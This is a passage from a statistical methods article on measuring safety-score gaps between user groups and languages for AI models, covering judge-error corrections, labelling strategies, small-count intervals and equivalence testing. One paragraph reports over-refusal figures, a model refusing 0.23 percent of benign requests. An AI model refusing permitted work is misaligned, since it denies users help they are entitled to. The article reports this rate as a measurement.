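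The judge in the earlier example created a false gap of 2.35 points between two groups whose true scores were both 95 percent. Correcting each group's score with the judge's error rates for that group (a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90 for A, 0.95 and 0.80 for B) gives 95 percent for both. Correcting both scores with the judge's average error rates gives 96.4 percent for A and 93.6 percent for B, which widens the false gap to 2.9 points.

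Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real data. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was available as a check. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points was as follows (95 percent intervals in brackets):

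| | Biology | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with an interval far from the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. It was wide because the correction divides by $J$, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. Even the best method overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

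Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. When $J$ is low, it is usually best to weaken the claim, because no formula can make up for a judge that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Safety judges can be this weak too. In the Japanese tests, the judge's $J$ was about 0.51 for one model and 0.37 for the other.

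A small difference in $J$ doesn't make it safe to share a correction, though. In mathematics, the interval for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear deficit for Gemma that didn't exist. The check is even weaker when most responses are safe. In the example above, $J$ is 0.88 for group A and 0.75 for group B. With 200 random labels per group, only about ten would be on unsafe responses. The margin of error for the difference in $J$ would be about 0.31, so the tester would probably conclude that the judge treats the groups alike.

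Fiedler compared models rather than groups of users. One model's responses to two groups may be more alike than two models' responses, which could make the judge's error rates more similar across the groups. But a tester can't assume this, so the safe choice is to have humans label responses from both groups.

### The limit set by the labels

Running more prompts shrinks only the first term of the variance, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. With unlimited prompts, the uncertainty from the labels remains. When scores are high, most of that comes from sensitivity, because the specificity term is multiplied by $(1-p)^2$, which is only 0.0025 at a score of 95 percent. Leaving that term out, and assuming that both groups have the same true score and error rates, the margin of error for the gap can't fall below

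$$1.96 \times \frac{p}{J}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_s}}$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90, a true score of 95 percent and 200 safe labelled responses per group, this is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.95}{0.88} \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02}{200}} = 0.030$$

or three points either way. If the calibration set also includes 50 unsafe responses per group, the margin is 5.4 points with 300 prompts per group, 3.3 points with 3,000 and 3.0 points with any number. A study that stops at 200 safe labels therefore can't reliably detect a three-point gap, however many responses the judge scores. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the tester would need almost 400 safe labels per group, even with unlimited prompts.

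*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same loss of statistical power in a different task, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a threshold. Every practical method tested had less power than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates, a difference the paper calls the "Oracle Gap".

The balance of labels also matters. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split:

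$$\frac{m_u}{m_s} \approx \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{spec}}{1-\text{sens}}}$$

In the example, that gives about 31 unsafe responses for every 200 safe ones. But nobody knows which responses are unsafe before labelling them, and a random sample with 200 safe responses would contain only ten or eleven unsafe ones.

#### When to ignore the judge

A tester with 400 human labels could also estimate the score from those labels alone, without a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is more precise than correcting the judge's score. By their formula, if a judge is 90 percent accurate on both safe and unsafe responses, the corrected score is more precise only when the true score is between 17 and 83 percent. With 95 percent accuracy, the range is 6 to 94 percent. Many safety scores are above 94 percent, so correcting even a 95 percent accurate judge can be less precise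 than using the human labels alone.

None of the seven judges tested on the Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of model comparisons, so whether to use a judge depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Adding the average human-minus-judge difference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. The tester takes the judge's score over all responses, then adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels on a random sample:

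$$p = q_{\text{all}} + (\text{human score} - \text{judge score})_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose the judge marks 91.25 percent of group B's responses safe. In a random sample of 400 of the group's responses, people mark 380 safe and the judge marks 365 safe. The difference is 15 responses, or 3.75 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's score gives a corrected score of 95 percent. The tester corrects group A's score the same way, using a sample of A's responses.

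A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$p = \text{human score}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{rest}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $q_{\text{rest}}$ is the judge's score on the responses without human labels. A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The tester chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge has little influence on the result.

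Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the plain method is more precise than inverting the error model unless the judge is perfect. For safe-or-unsafe labels, the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using sets of 414 to 494 comparisons with human labels for a tenth of each set. The 90 percent intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for inversion.

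Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer inversion, because it still works when the share of safe responses differs between the calibration set and the test set. In their simulation, the true share was 50 percent in the test set and between 25 and 75 percent in the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two shares differed, but inversion was not.

For a safety gap, the choice between prediction-powered inference and inversion depends on where the human labels come from. A tester who labels a random sample of the study's own responses meets the condition for prediction-powered inference and should use it. Inversion is better for reusing labels from an older test, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both tests. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that they are, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt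 could change them.

#### How many labels and how good a judge

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested these corrections in simulations. Significance tests on raw judge scores produced many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with people. One biased judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, but tests on its scores found a significant difference in about 37 percent of comparisons where none existed. Arawjo concludes that testers should correct the scores even when agreement looks good.

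The value of a judge depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. If people label $m$ of $N$ responses, the tuned method makes those labels worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)}$$

labels without a judge. Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 agrees with people on 94 percent of responses when 95 percent are safe, but its $\rho^2$ is only 0.33. Agreement is easy when nearly every response is safe.

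Arawjo also recommends at least 30 random labels per condition. That is a minimum for a valid test, and detecting a small gap takes far more. With 30 human labels and 3,000 judged responses per group, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90, each group's estimate is about as precise as one from 77 human labels alone. The margin of error for the gap is still almost seven points.

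Two of Arawjo's other rules apply to safety gaps. If a study gives the model the same prompts for both groups, people should label both responses to each sampled prompt so that the tester can correct the paired difference. Nobody should adjust the judge's instructions after looking at the labels used for the correction, because the judge would then look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest.

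### Labelling by the judge's verdict

In a random sample, most of the human labels go to responses that everyone agrees are safe. Suppose group A has 3,000 responses, of which 150 are unsafe, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 192 responses as unsafe, and 135 of them are. It passes the other 2,808, including 15 unsafe ones. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 unsafe responses.

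The tester could instead have people label all 192 flagged responses and a random 208 of the passed ones. That is also 400 labels, but they include 135 of the 150 unsafe responses and all of the judge's false alarms. The only remaining question is how many unsafe responses the judge passed. If people find one among the 208, the estimated number of safe responses is

$$57 + 2{,}808 \times \frac{207}{208} = 2{,}851.5$$

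which is a score of 95.05 percent. The 57 are the flagged responses that turned out to be safe. The tester has to weight the two parts by their true sizes like this, because a plain average over the 400 labels would make the model look far less safe than it is.

The table compares the margins of error for the gap when each group has 3,000 responses, 400 human labels and a true score of 95 percent:

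| Use of the 400 labels per group | Judge with sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.90 | Judge with sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample, judge ignored | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Random sample, error model inverted | ±2.8 | ±4.7 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 | ±3.6 |
| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 | ±2.5 |
| All flagged responses and a random sample of passed ones | ±1.7 | ±2.5 |

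Labelling by verdict gives the narrowest interval with the better judge, but it has no clear advantage over the tuned method with the weaker one. The weaker judge flags about 262 responses, and labelling all of them leaves few labels for the responses it passes. Labelling only half of the flagged responses and more of the passed ones would reduce the margin to 2.0 points.

The method suits high scores because the judge then flags few responses. If the true score were 70 percent, the better judge would flag 852 of the 3,000 responses, more than twice the labelling budget.

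Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied a more general version for social media. A classifier sorts posts by how likely they are to break the rules, and people label a sample from each level. In simulations on news comments, where 4.1 percent of the comments that a filter had missed were toxic, the best version needed half as many labels as random sampling. They suggest labelling a few posts at each level first and using the results to divide the remaining labels among the levels.

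They point out that an inaccurate or unfair judge can't bias the estimate, because people make the final decision. If the judge is worse at recognizing unsafe responses to group B, the interval for B will be wider, but B's score will still be right on average. This requires people to check a sample of the responses the judge passed in both groups. Checking only the flagged responses would correct the false alarms but miss every unsafe response the judge passed.

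The correction's main weakness is that it depends on the small number of unsafe responses among those the judge passed. In the example, each one that people find represents 13.5 responses and moves the score by 0.45 points. Nearly a third of the time, they would find none, and the usual formula would then imply with certainty that the judge missed nothing. The table's margins are therefore approximate, and a real study needs methods suited to counts near zero, which the next section covers.

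Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had similar trouble in practice. They used language models to look for flaws in records of AI agents at work and had people check flagged and unflagged cases. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate what share the models caught. If one in ten records had a flaw, finding that many would have meant reading about 1,000 records. Even when they used the models' verdicts to choose which records to check, they struggled to reach 100. For one kind of flaw, the interval for the share that a model caught ran from 42 to 100 percent.

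The human reviewers in that test could also see the models' output, which may have influenced them. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), people labelled responses chosen according to the judge's verdict, but they didn't see the verdict. Other testers can easily do the same if they shuffle flagged and passed responses together.

### When the labellers disagree

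All these corrections move the score towards the human labels, even if the labels are wrong. If labellers wrongly mark 2 percent of group B's safe responses as unsafe and make no such mistakes for group A, every method in the table will put B's score about two points too low. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements.

People often disagree about what is harmful. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases. That figure overstates the disagreement about safety, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement and because the responses came from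 a model without safety filtering. But a tester who converts such ratings into safe or unsafe labels will still have many borderline cases.

Some of the disagreement is between groups. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings but did affect ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness. People also disagreed widely within each group, so one woman's labels are a poor guide to women's views in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group that Ali and colleagues examined.

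This creates a problem if each population labels its own responses, as often happens when the populations speak different languages. Suppose labellers from both populations label both sets of responses, with these invented results:

| | Responses to A | Responses to B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labellers from A | 95% safe | 93% safe | 2 points |
| Labellers from B | 92% safe | 89% safe | 3 points |

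If each population had labelled only its own responses, the scores would have been 95 and 89, a gap of six points. At least half of that gap would have come from B's labellers applying a stricter standard.

The right figure depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model treats the groups differently, the same people should label both sets, and the gap is two or three points. If "safe" means that the people who receive the response consider it safe, six points is a fair answer, but it reflects both the model's behavior and the groups' standards. A tester has to choose between these definitions before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick the gap they prefer.

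Having every labeller work on both sets also makes the gap depend less on who the labellers are. Labellers, like personas, are a sample from a population, and one unusually strict person can shift a score by several points. If that person labels both groups' responses, much of the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If two or three people label only A's responses and another two or three label only B's, differences in their personal standards become part of the gap, and more labels from the same people won't remove those differences.

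When the two groups write in different languages, only bilingual people can label both sets, and their standards may differ from those of people who speak only one of the languages. Having them relabel a random sample from each group is still a useful check on the original gap between the groups.

Majority labels hide how closely labellers agreed. Three labellers who vote two to one produce the same label as three who agree. If more of B's responses are called safe by only two of three labellers, the groups can have equal majority scores while B's members are more likely to receive a response that one labeller considered unsafe. Reporting the average share of labellers who call a response safe, alongside the majority score, would reveal this difference. Prediction-powered inference can correct the judge's scores towards that average just as well, since it only needs a human score for each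 sampled response.

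## Scores close to 100 percent and claims of no difference

A model that is 99 percent safe will fail about three times in a set of 300 prompts, so one more or one fewer failure changes the failure rate by a third. The usual confidence interval assumes that such counts follow a bell curve, and it can be badly wrong for scores near 100 percent.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

The usual interval (1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate) takes its standard error from the observed score. If no prompt fails, the observed score is 100 percent, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100 to 100. That happens with 20 prompts as well as with 20,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give real examples from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some intervals shrank to nothing and others extended below 0 or above 100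 percent. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

They also ran simulations, in which the true score is known. They drew 100 true scores evenly from the range between 0 and 100 percent. For each score, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all, and counted how often the interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time.

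That shortfall is an average over all true scores, most of them nowhere near 100 percent, and it is larger for scores close to 100. If the true score is 99 percent and the test has 100 prompts, 37 percent of tests will have no failures, and each of those will produce an interval of zero width that misses the true score. The usual interval therefore contains the true score only 63 percent of the time. With 400 prompts the figure is 91 percent, and nearly all the misses make the model look safer than it is.

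Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, has the same problem. Resampling 400 safe responses always gives 400 safe responses, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that it performed poorly on small datasets too.

### Three failures against nine

Suppose a model fails on 3 of 400 prompts for group A and on 9 of a separate 400 for group B. Its safety scores are 99.25 and 97.75 percent, a gap of 1.5 points.

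The Wilson interval, one of two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, changes where the standard error comes from. For every possible true rate, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error which that true rate would imply. The interval contains all the true rates that pass. With an observed failure rate $f$, $n$ prompts and $z = 1.96$, the result is

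$$\frac{f + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval never goes below 0 or above 100 percent, and it keeps a sensible width when there are no failures. With a true score of 99 percent and 100 prompts, it contains the true score 92 percent of the time, which is short of 95 percent but much better than the usual interval's 63 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true score at least 95 percent of the time, but it tends to be wider than necessary.

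For the gap, Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals. If they run from $l_A$ to $u_A$ and from $l_B$ to $u_B$, the limits for $f_B - f_A$ are

$$(f_B - f_A) - \sqrt{(f_B - l_B)^2 + (u_A - f_A)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad (f_B - f_A) + \sqrt{(u_B - f_B)^2 + (f_A - l_A)^2}$$

In the Bayesian alternative, the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the data. After $k$ failures in $n$ prompts, the failure rate has a beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + n - k$. The tester draws a few thousand values from each group's distribution, subtracts one set from the other, and takes the middle 95 percent of the differences.

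| | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 0.75% | 2.25% | 1.5 points |
| Usual interval | −0.1% to 1.6% | 0.8% to 3.7% | −0.2 to 3.2 points |
| Wilson, with Newcombe for the gap | 0.3% to 2.2% | 1.2% to 4.2% | −0.3 to 3.5 points |
| Bayesian | 0.3% to 2.2% | 1.2% to 4.2% | −0.2 to 3.4 points |

The usual method's interval for group A's failure rate includes impossible negative values, but its interval for the gap is only slightly off. The method does worse with fewer failures. If one group has no failures in 400 and the other has 4 in 400, the usual interval for the gap runs from 0.02 to 1.98 points, so the difference looks significant. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.1 to 2.5 points, which includes zero. It is more believable because, if the groups had the same failure rate, all four failures would fall in one group about one time in eight.

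The Bayesian method also gives a probability that B's true failure rate is higher than A's, which is 95.5 percent here. The interval can still include zero because it leaves out only 2.5 percent of the probability at each end, and the probability that A's rate is higher is 4.5 percent. The starting assumption has some influence because it works like adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe response to each group, which raises A's estimated failure rate from 0.75 to 1.0 percent. Bowyer and colleagues defend this assumption as uninformative. In their tests with models likely to score very high or very low, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

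If both groups got the same 400 prompts, these intervals for the gap no longer apply, and the result depends heavily on how many prompts the model failed for both groups. Suppose it failed three prompts for A, and the same three plus six more for B. The exact McNemar test then compares the six prompts it failed only for B with the zero it failed only for A, and gives p = 0.03. If it failed no prompt for both groups, the test compares nine with three and gives p = 0.15.

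Prompts that come in related groups, or clusters, also need more care. In the simulations, even clustered standard errors produced intervals that were too narrow when the dataset was small. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced accurate intervals at every dataset size.

### No failures at all

If a model's true failure rate is $f$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $f$ gives

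$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three: after $n$ prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. (The Wilson interval's upper limit is closer to $3.8/n$, because it leaves out only 2.5 percent at that end.)

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and reported that it responded safely to all of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 requests without a failure. If a model had a perfect score on 300 prompts for each of two groups, Newcombe's interval for the gap between the groups would still run from -1.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

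The rule assumes independent prompts, so 30 requests in ten wordings each don't count as 300. It also assumes that every failure is detected. If a judge model catches only 80 percent of unsafe responses and finds none, the true failure rate could still be as high as $3/(0.8n)$, or 1.25 percent for 300 prompts.

The same reasoning applies when the judge's verdict determines which responses people label. In the earlier example, people checked 208 of the 2,808 responses that the judge had passed. If they found no unsafe ones, up to 1.4 percent of the passed responses could still be unsafe, which is about 40 responses, or 1.3 points of the safety score. If they found one, the Wilson interval runs from 2 to 75 unsafe responses among the 2,808.

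### Half a point, or twice the failures

If a model scores 99.5 percent for group A and 99.0 percent for group B, the gap is half a point. But group B gets twice as many unsafe responses, 100 per 10,000 harmful requests compared with 50 for group A.

The difference in points is the better measure of total harm, because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the number of extra unsafe responses. The ratio better describes how unequal the risk is. Half a point would be a minor change for a model that fails 20 percent of the time, but here it doubles B's risk.

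A ratio on its own can alarm people about almost nothing, since two failures in a million are also twice as many as one. It also depends on what the author counts. B's members are twice as likely as A's to get an unsafe response, and 0.5 percent less likely to get a safe one. An author should therefore give both failure rates and the number of prompts. (A later section uses log odds to compare gaps between models with different overall scores.)

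*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of benign requests, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. The post calls this "importantly worse" but still acceptable. Both judgments are reasonable, because Opus's refusal rate was more than four times Sonnet's, but the difference was only 18 refusals per 10,000 requests.

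Ratios of small counts are also very uncertain. If each group has $n$ prompts, with $k_A$ and $k_B$ failures, an approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{k_B}{k_A} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_A} + \frac{1}{k_B} - \frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

If two groups have 3 and 9 failures in 400 prompts each, the ratio is 3 and its interval runs from 0.8 to 11. For 2 and 4 failures (scores of 99.5 and 99.0), the ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 11. Reporting "twice as many failures" would be premature with so little data. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this half-point gap reliably takes about 4,670 prompts per group, and even then the interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.2 to 3.3.

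### Showing that a model is equally safe

Developers often want to claim that a model is as safe for one group as for another, or as safe as its predecessor, but the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the developer's report on its tests of the model, reports that the model behaved appropriately in 95 percent (±4 points) of multi-turn child safety conversations on claude.ai. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 97 percent (±3 points). Anthropic correctly described the difference as not statistically significant.

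If these are independent scores with ordinary 95 percent margins, the interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of Opus 4.8 to 7 points against it. The test therefore can't rule out that the new model is noticeably worse. The card's multi-turn scores for suicide and self-harm without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) have margins of 14 points, consistent with about 50 conversations. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 20 points. A test that small will find "no significant difference" between models or groups that differ a lot. A developer who relied on significance alone would therefore benefit from running small tests.

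#### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is no meaningful difference. Before collecting data, the tester sets an equivalence margin, the largest gap agreed to be too small to matter. The tester must then show that the true gap is smaller than this margin in both directions.

The tester computes a 90 percent interval for the gap, using 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the tester declares the groups equivalent. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5 percent error rate. If the true gap is as large as the margin, the tester will wrongly declare equivalence at most about 5 percent of the time.

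For the sample size, suppose both groups have a true score of $p$. The estimated gap then scatters around zero, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard errors of its centre. For an 80 percent chance of success, the margin $\Delta$ must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{8.56 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} \quad \text{per group}$$

Prompts needed per group, to the nearest ten:

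| True score of both groups | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 8,140 | 2,030 | 900 |
| 98% | 3,360 | 840 | 370 |
| 99% | 1,700 | 420 | 190 |

The smallest entries are rough, since 190 prompts at 99 percent would produce about two failures per group. With so few failures, the tester should use Newcombe's interval with 1.645 in place of 1.96. Fewer prompts are needed if both groups get the same ones. At a margin of 2 points, about 1,070 prompts are enough if the groups' results differ on 5 percent of them.

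The table's figures apply only if the groups are equally safe. If the true scores are 95 and 94 percent, a study with 2,030 prompts per group has about a 40 percent chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 6,420 prompts per group.

Two groups' scores can differ significantly and still be close enough to count as equivalent. With 20,000 prompts per group, scores of 95.0 and 94.4 differ significantly, but the gap is almost certainly smaller than 2 points. Small studies often can't show either a difference or equivalence. If one group has 3 failures in 400 and the other has 9 in 400, Newcombe's 90 percent interval for the gap reaches 3.1 points, so the groups would not count as equivalent even with a 3-point margin.

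#### Choosing the margin

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, because someone who has seen an interval that reaches 2.8 points can easily decide that 3 points was acceptable all along. The margin should also depend on the expected score. Two points may be sensible at 95 percent, where it allows B a failure rate of 7 percent if A's is 5 percent. At 99 percent, the same margin would let B fail three times as often as A. A half-point margin would limit B to one and a half times A's failure rate, but showing that B is within that limit takes about 6,780 prompts per group.

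Measurement errors need more attention when testing for equivalence than when looking for a gap, because the judge's errors can shrink a real gap enough to make the groups look equivalent. With the earlier judge, whose sensitivity was 0.95 and specificity 0.80, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.5. A tester who uses its uncorrected scores should therefore shrink the margin from 2 points to 1.5, which raises the requirement at 95 percent safe from 2,030 prompts to about 6,080. Adjusting the margin isn't enough if the judge's errors differ between the groups.

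### Safety by language in system cards

System cards are a natural place to look for evidence that a model is equally safe across languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its main results table combines the languages into one rate for each model. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 (*System Card* (2026), from June) do the same.

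A combined rate sets some limits on how much the rates for individual languages can differ. The table below gives these limits, assuming that each language has the same number of requests, that responses are independent and that the margins are ordinary 95 percent intervals. "API" means the model without a system prompt.

| Model and setting | Safe responses, all languages | Responses that would give this margin | Largest gap if one language had all the failures | Margin for a gap between two languages |
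| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% ± 0.73 | about 3,600 | 37 points | ± 2.7 points |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% ± 0.08 | about 28,000 | 3.3 points | ± 0.3 points |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% ± 0.16 | about 53,000 | 26 points | ± 0.6 points |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.65% ± 0.15 | about 55,000 | 23 points | ± 0.6 points |

On claude.ai, the combined rate for Fable 5.1 is enough to limit how much the languages could have differed. Even if every failure had occurred in one language, that language would have scored 96.7 percent. The combined API rates rule out very little. Opus 5's rate of 96.34 percent, for example, is consistent with 97 percent in six languages and 92.4 percent in the seventh.

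The last column shows that with separate rates for each language, readers could detect or rule out gaps of about a point for Opus 5, but a three-point gap would still be hard to detect for Fable 5.1 on the API. If the seven versions of a request are translations of each other, a paired comparison of two languages would be more precise than these margins indicate, but the combined margin would be too narrow if it treats the versions as independent.

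Failures also tend to cluster by topic. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 on the API, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. It also says that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A gap between two languages could likewise come from one topic and a strict grading rule. Separate rates for each language would not show this unless they were also broken down by topic.

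*Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, does mention "minimal differences" across the same seven languages. It gives no margin, so it is hard to know what "minimal" means. The model failed on 2.16 percent of the harmful requests. If it failed on 1.7 percent in one language and 2.7 percent in another, the rates would differ by one percentage point, but the second would be about 1.6 times the first.

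The usual interval can extend past 100 percent, as it does in the child safety results. For single-turn harmful requests on the API, the Fable 5.1 card gives a score of 99.90 percent with a margin of 0.15, which puts the upper limit at 100.05 percent. That margin corresponds to about 1,700 responses with roughly two failures, for which the Wilson interval runs from 99.57 to 99.97 percent. Opus 5 scored 100 percent, with no margin given. If that result also came from 1,700 responses, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.18 percent, which is higher than the 0.10 percent observed for Fable 5.1.

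## Comparing many groups at once

A study of ten user populations contains 45 pairs of groups, and authors usually report the gap between the best score and the worst. That gap will be large even if the model is equally safe for everyone, because chance raises some scores and lowers others, and authors pick the two extremes.

### The best-to-worst gap when nothing differs

Suppose a model is 95 percent safe for each of ten groups, and each group gets its own 500 prompts. Each score then has a standard error of 0.97 points. In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest lies on average 3.08 standard errors above the lowest, so the expected gap between the best and worst group is 3.0 points. More groups make it larger:

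| Equally safe groups | Pairs | Average best-to-worst gap | Gap exceeded in 5 percent of studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 45 | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 190 | 3.6 points | 4.9 points |

In the ordinary two-group test, any gap above 2.7 points is significant here. With ten equally safe groups, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 45 pairs will show a gap that large.

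Giving every group the same 500 prompts reduces the problem. If any two groups' results differ on 5 percent of the prompts, the expected gap between the best and worst groups falls to 2.2 points. Using a single persona per group makes the problem far worse. If personas for the same group vary by two points, as in the earlier example, the gap between the best and worst of ten equally safe populations with separate prompts would average 6.8 points.

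Small groups are the most likely to have extreme scores. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the best and the worst. The rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as they would by chance alone.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, found that the system wrongly flagged safe items 7.97 percentage points more often when their language was unknown than when it was English. But the unknown group had only 12 safe items, of which the system flagged two. With one fewer flag, the group's rate would have been slightly lower than the English rate. The audit properly reports that no pair of groups differed significantly and that the comparison had about 11 percent power.

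*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the gap between the best and worst group scores, and five similar measures, overstate the differences between groups. In the paper's simulations, which split 5,000 people evenly among the groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A tester who compares 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore conclude that a model's scores vary more by language than by age when the true variation is the same.

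### Do the groups differ at all?

Before looking at any pair, the tester should check whether the scores vary more than chance would explain. Here are invented results for ten groups with 500 separate prompts each:

| Safety score | Unsafe responses |
| --- | --- |
| 97.0% | 15 |
| 96.4% | 18 |
| 96.0% | 20 |
| 95.8% | 21 |
| 95.4% | 23 |
| 95.0% | 25 |
| 94.6% | 27 |
| 94.4% | 28 |
| 93.4% | 33 |
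| 92.0% | 40 |

The standard check is a chi-squared test. With $p_g$ as the score of group $g$, $n_g$ as its number of prompts and $\bar p$ as the overall score, the statistic is

$$Q = \sum_g \frac{n_g\,(p_g - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If ten groups are equally safe, $Q$ averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5 percent of the time. Here it is 20.9 (p = 0.013), so the groups probably differ. If $Q$ had been 12, the tester should have reported that the study found no clear variation and left the five-point gap between the top and bottom groups out of the headline.

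### How large is the true spread?

As with the spread between personas, the tester can estimate the true spread between groups by subtracting the noise:

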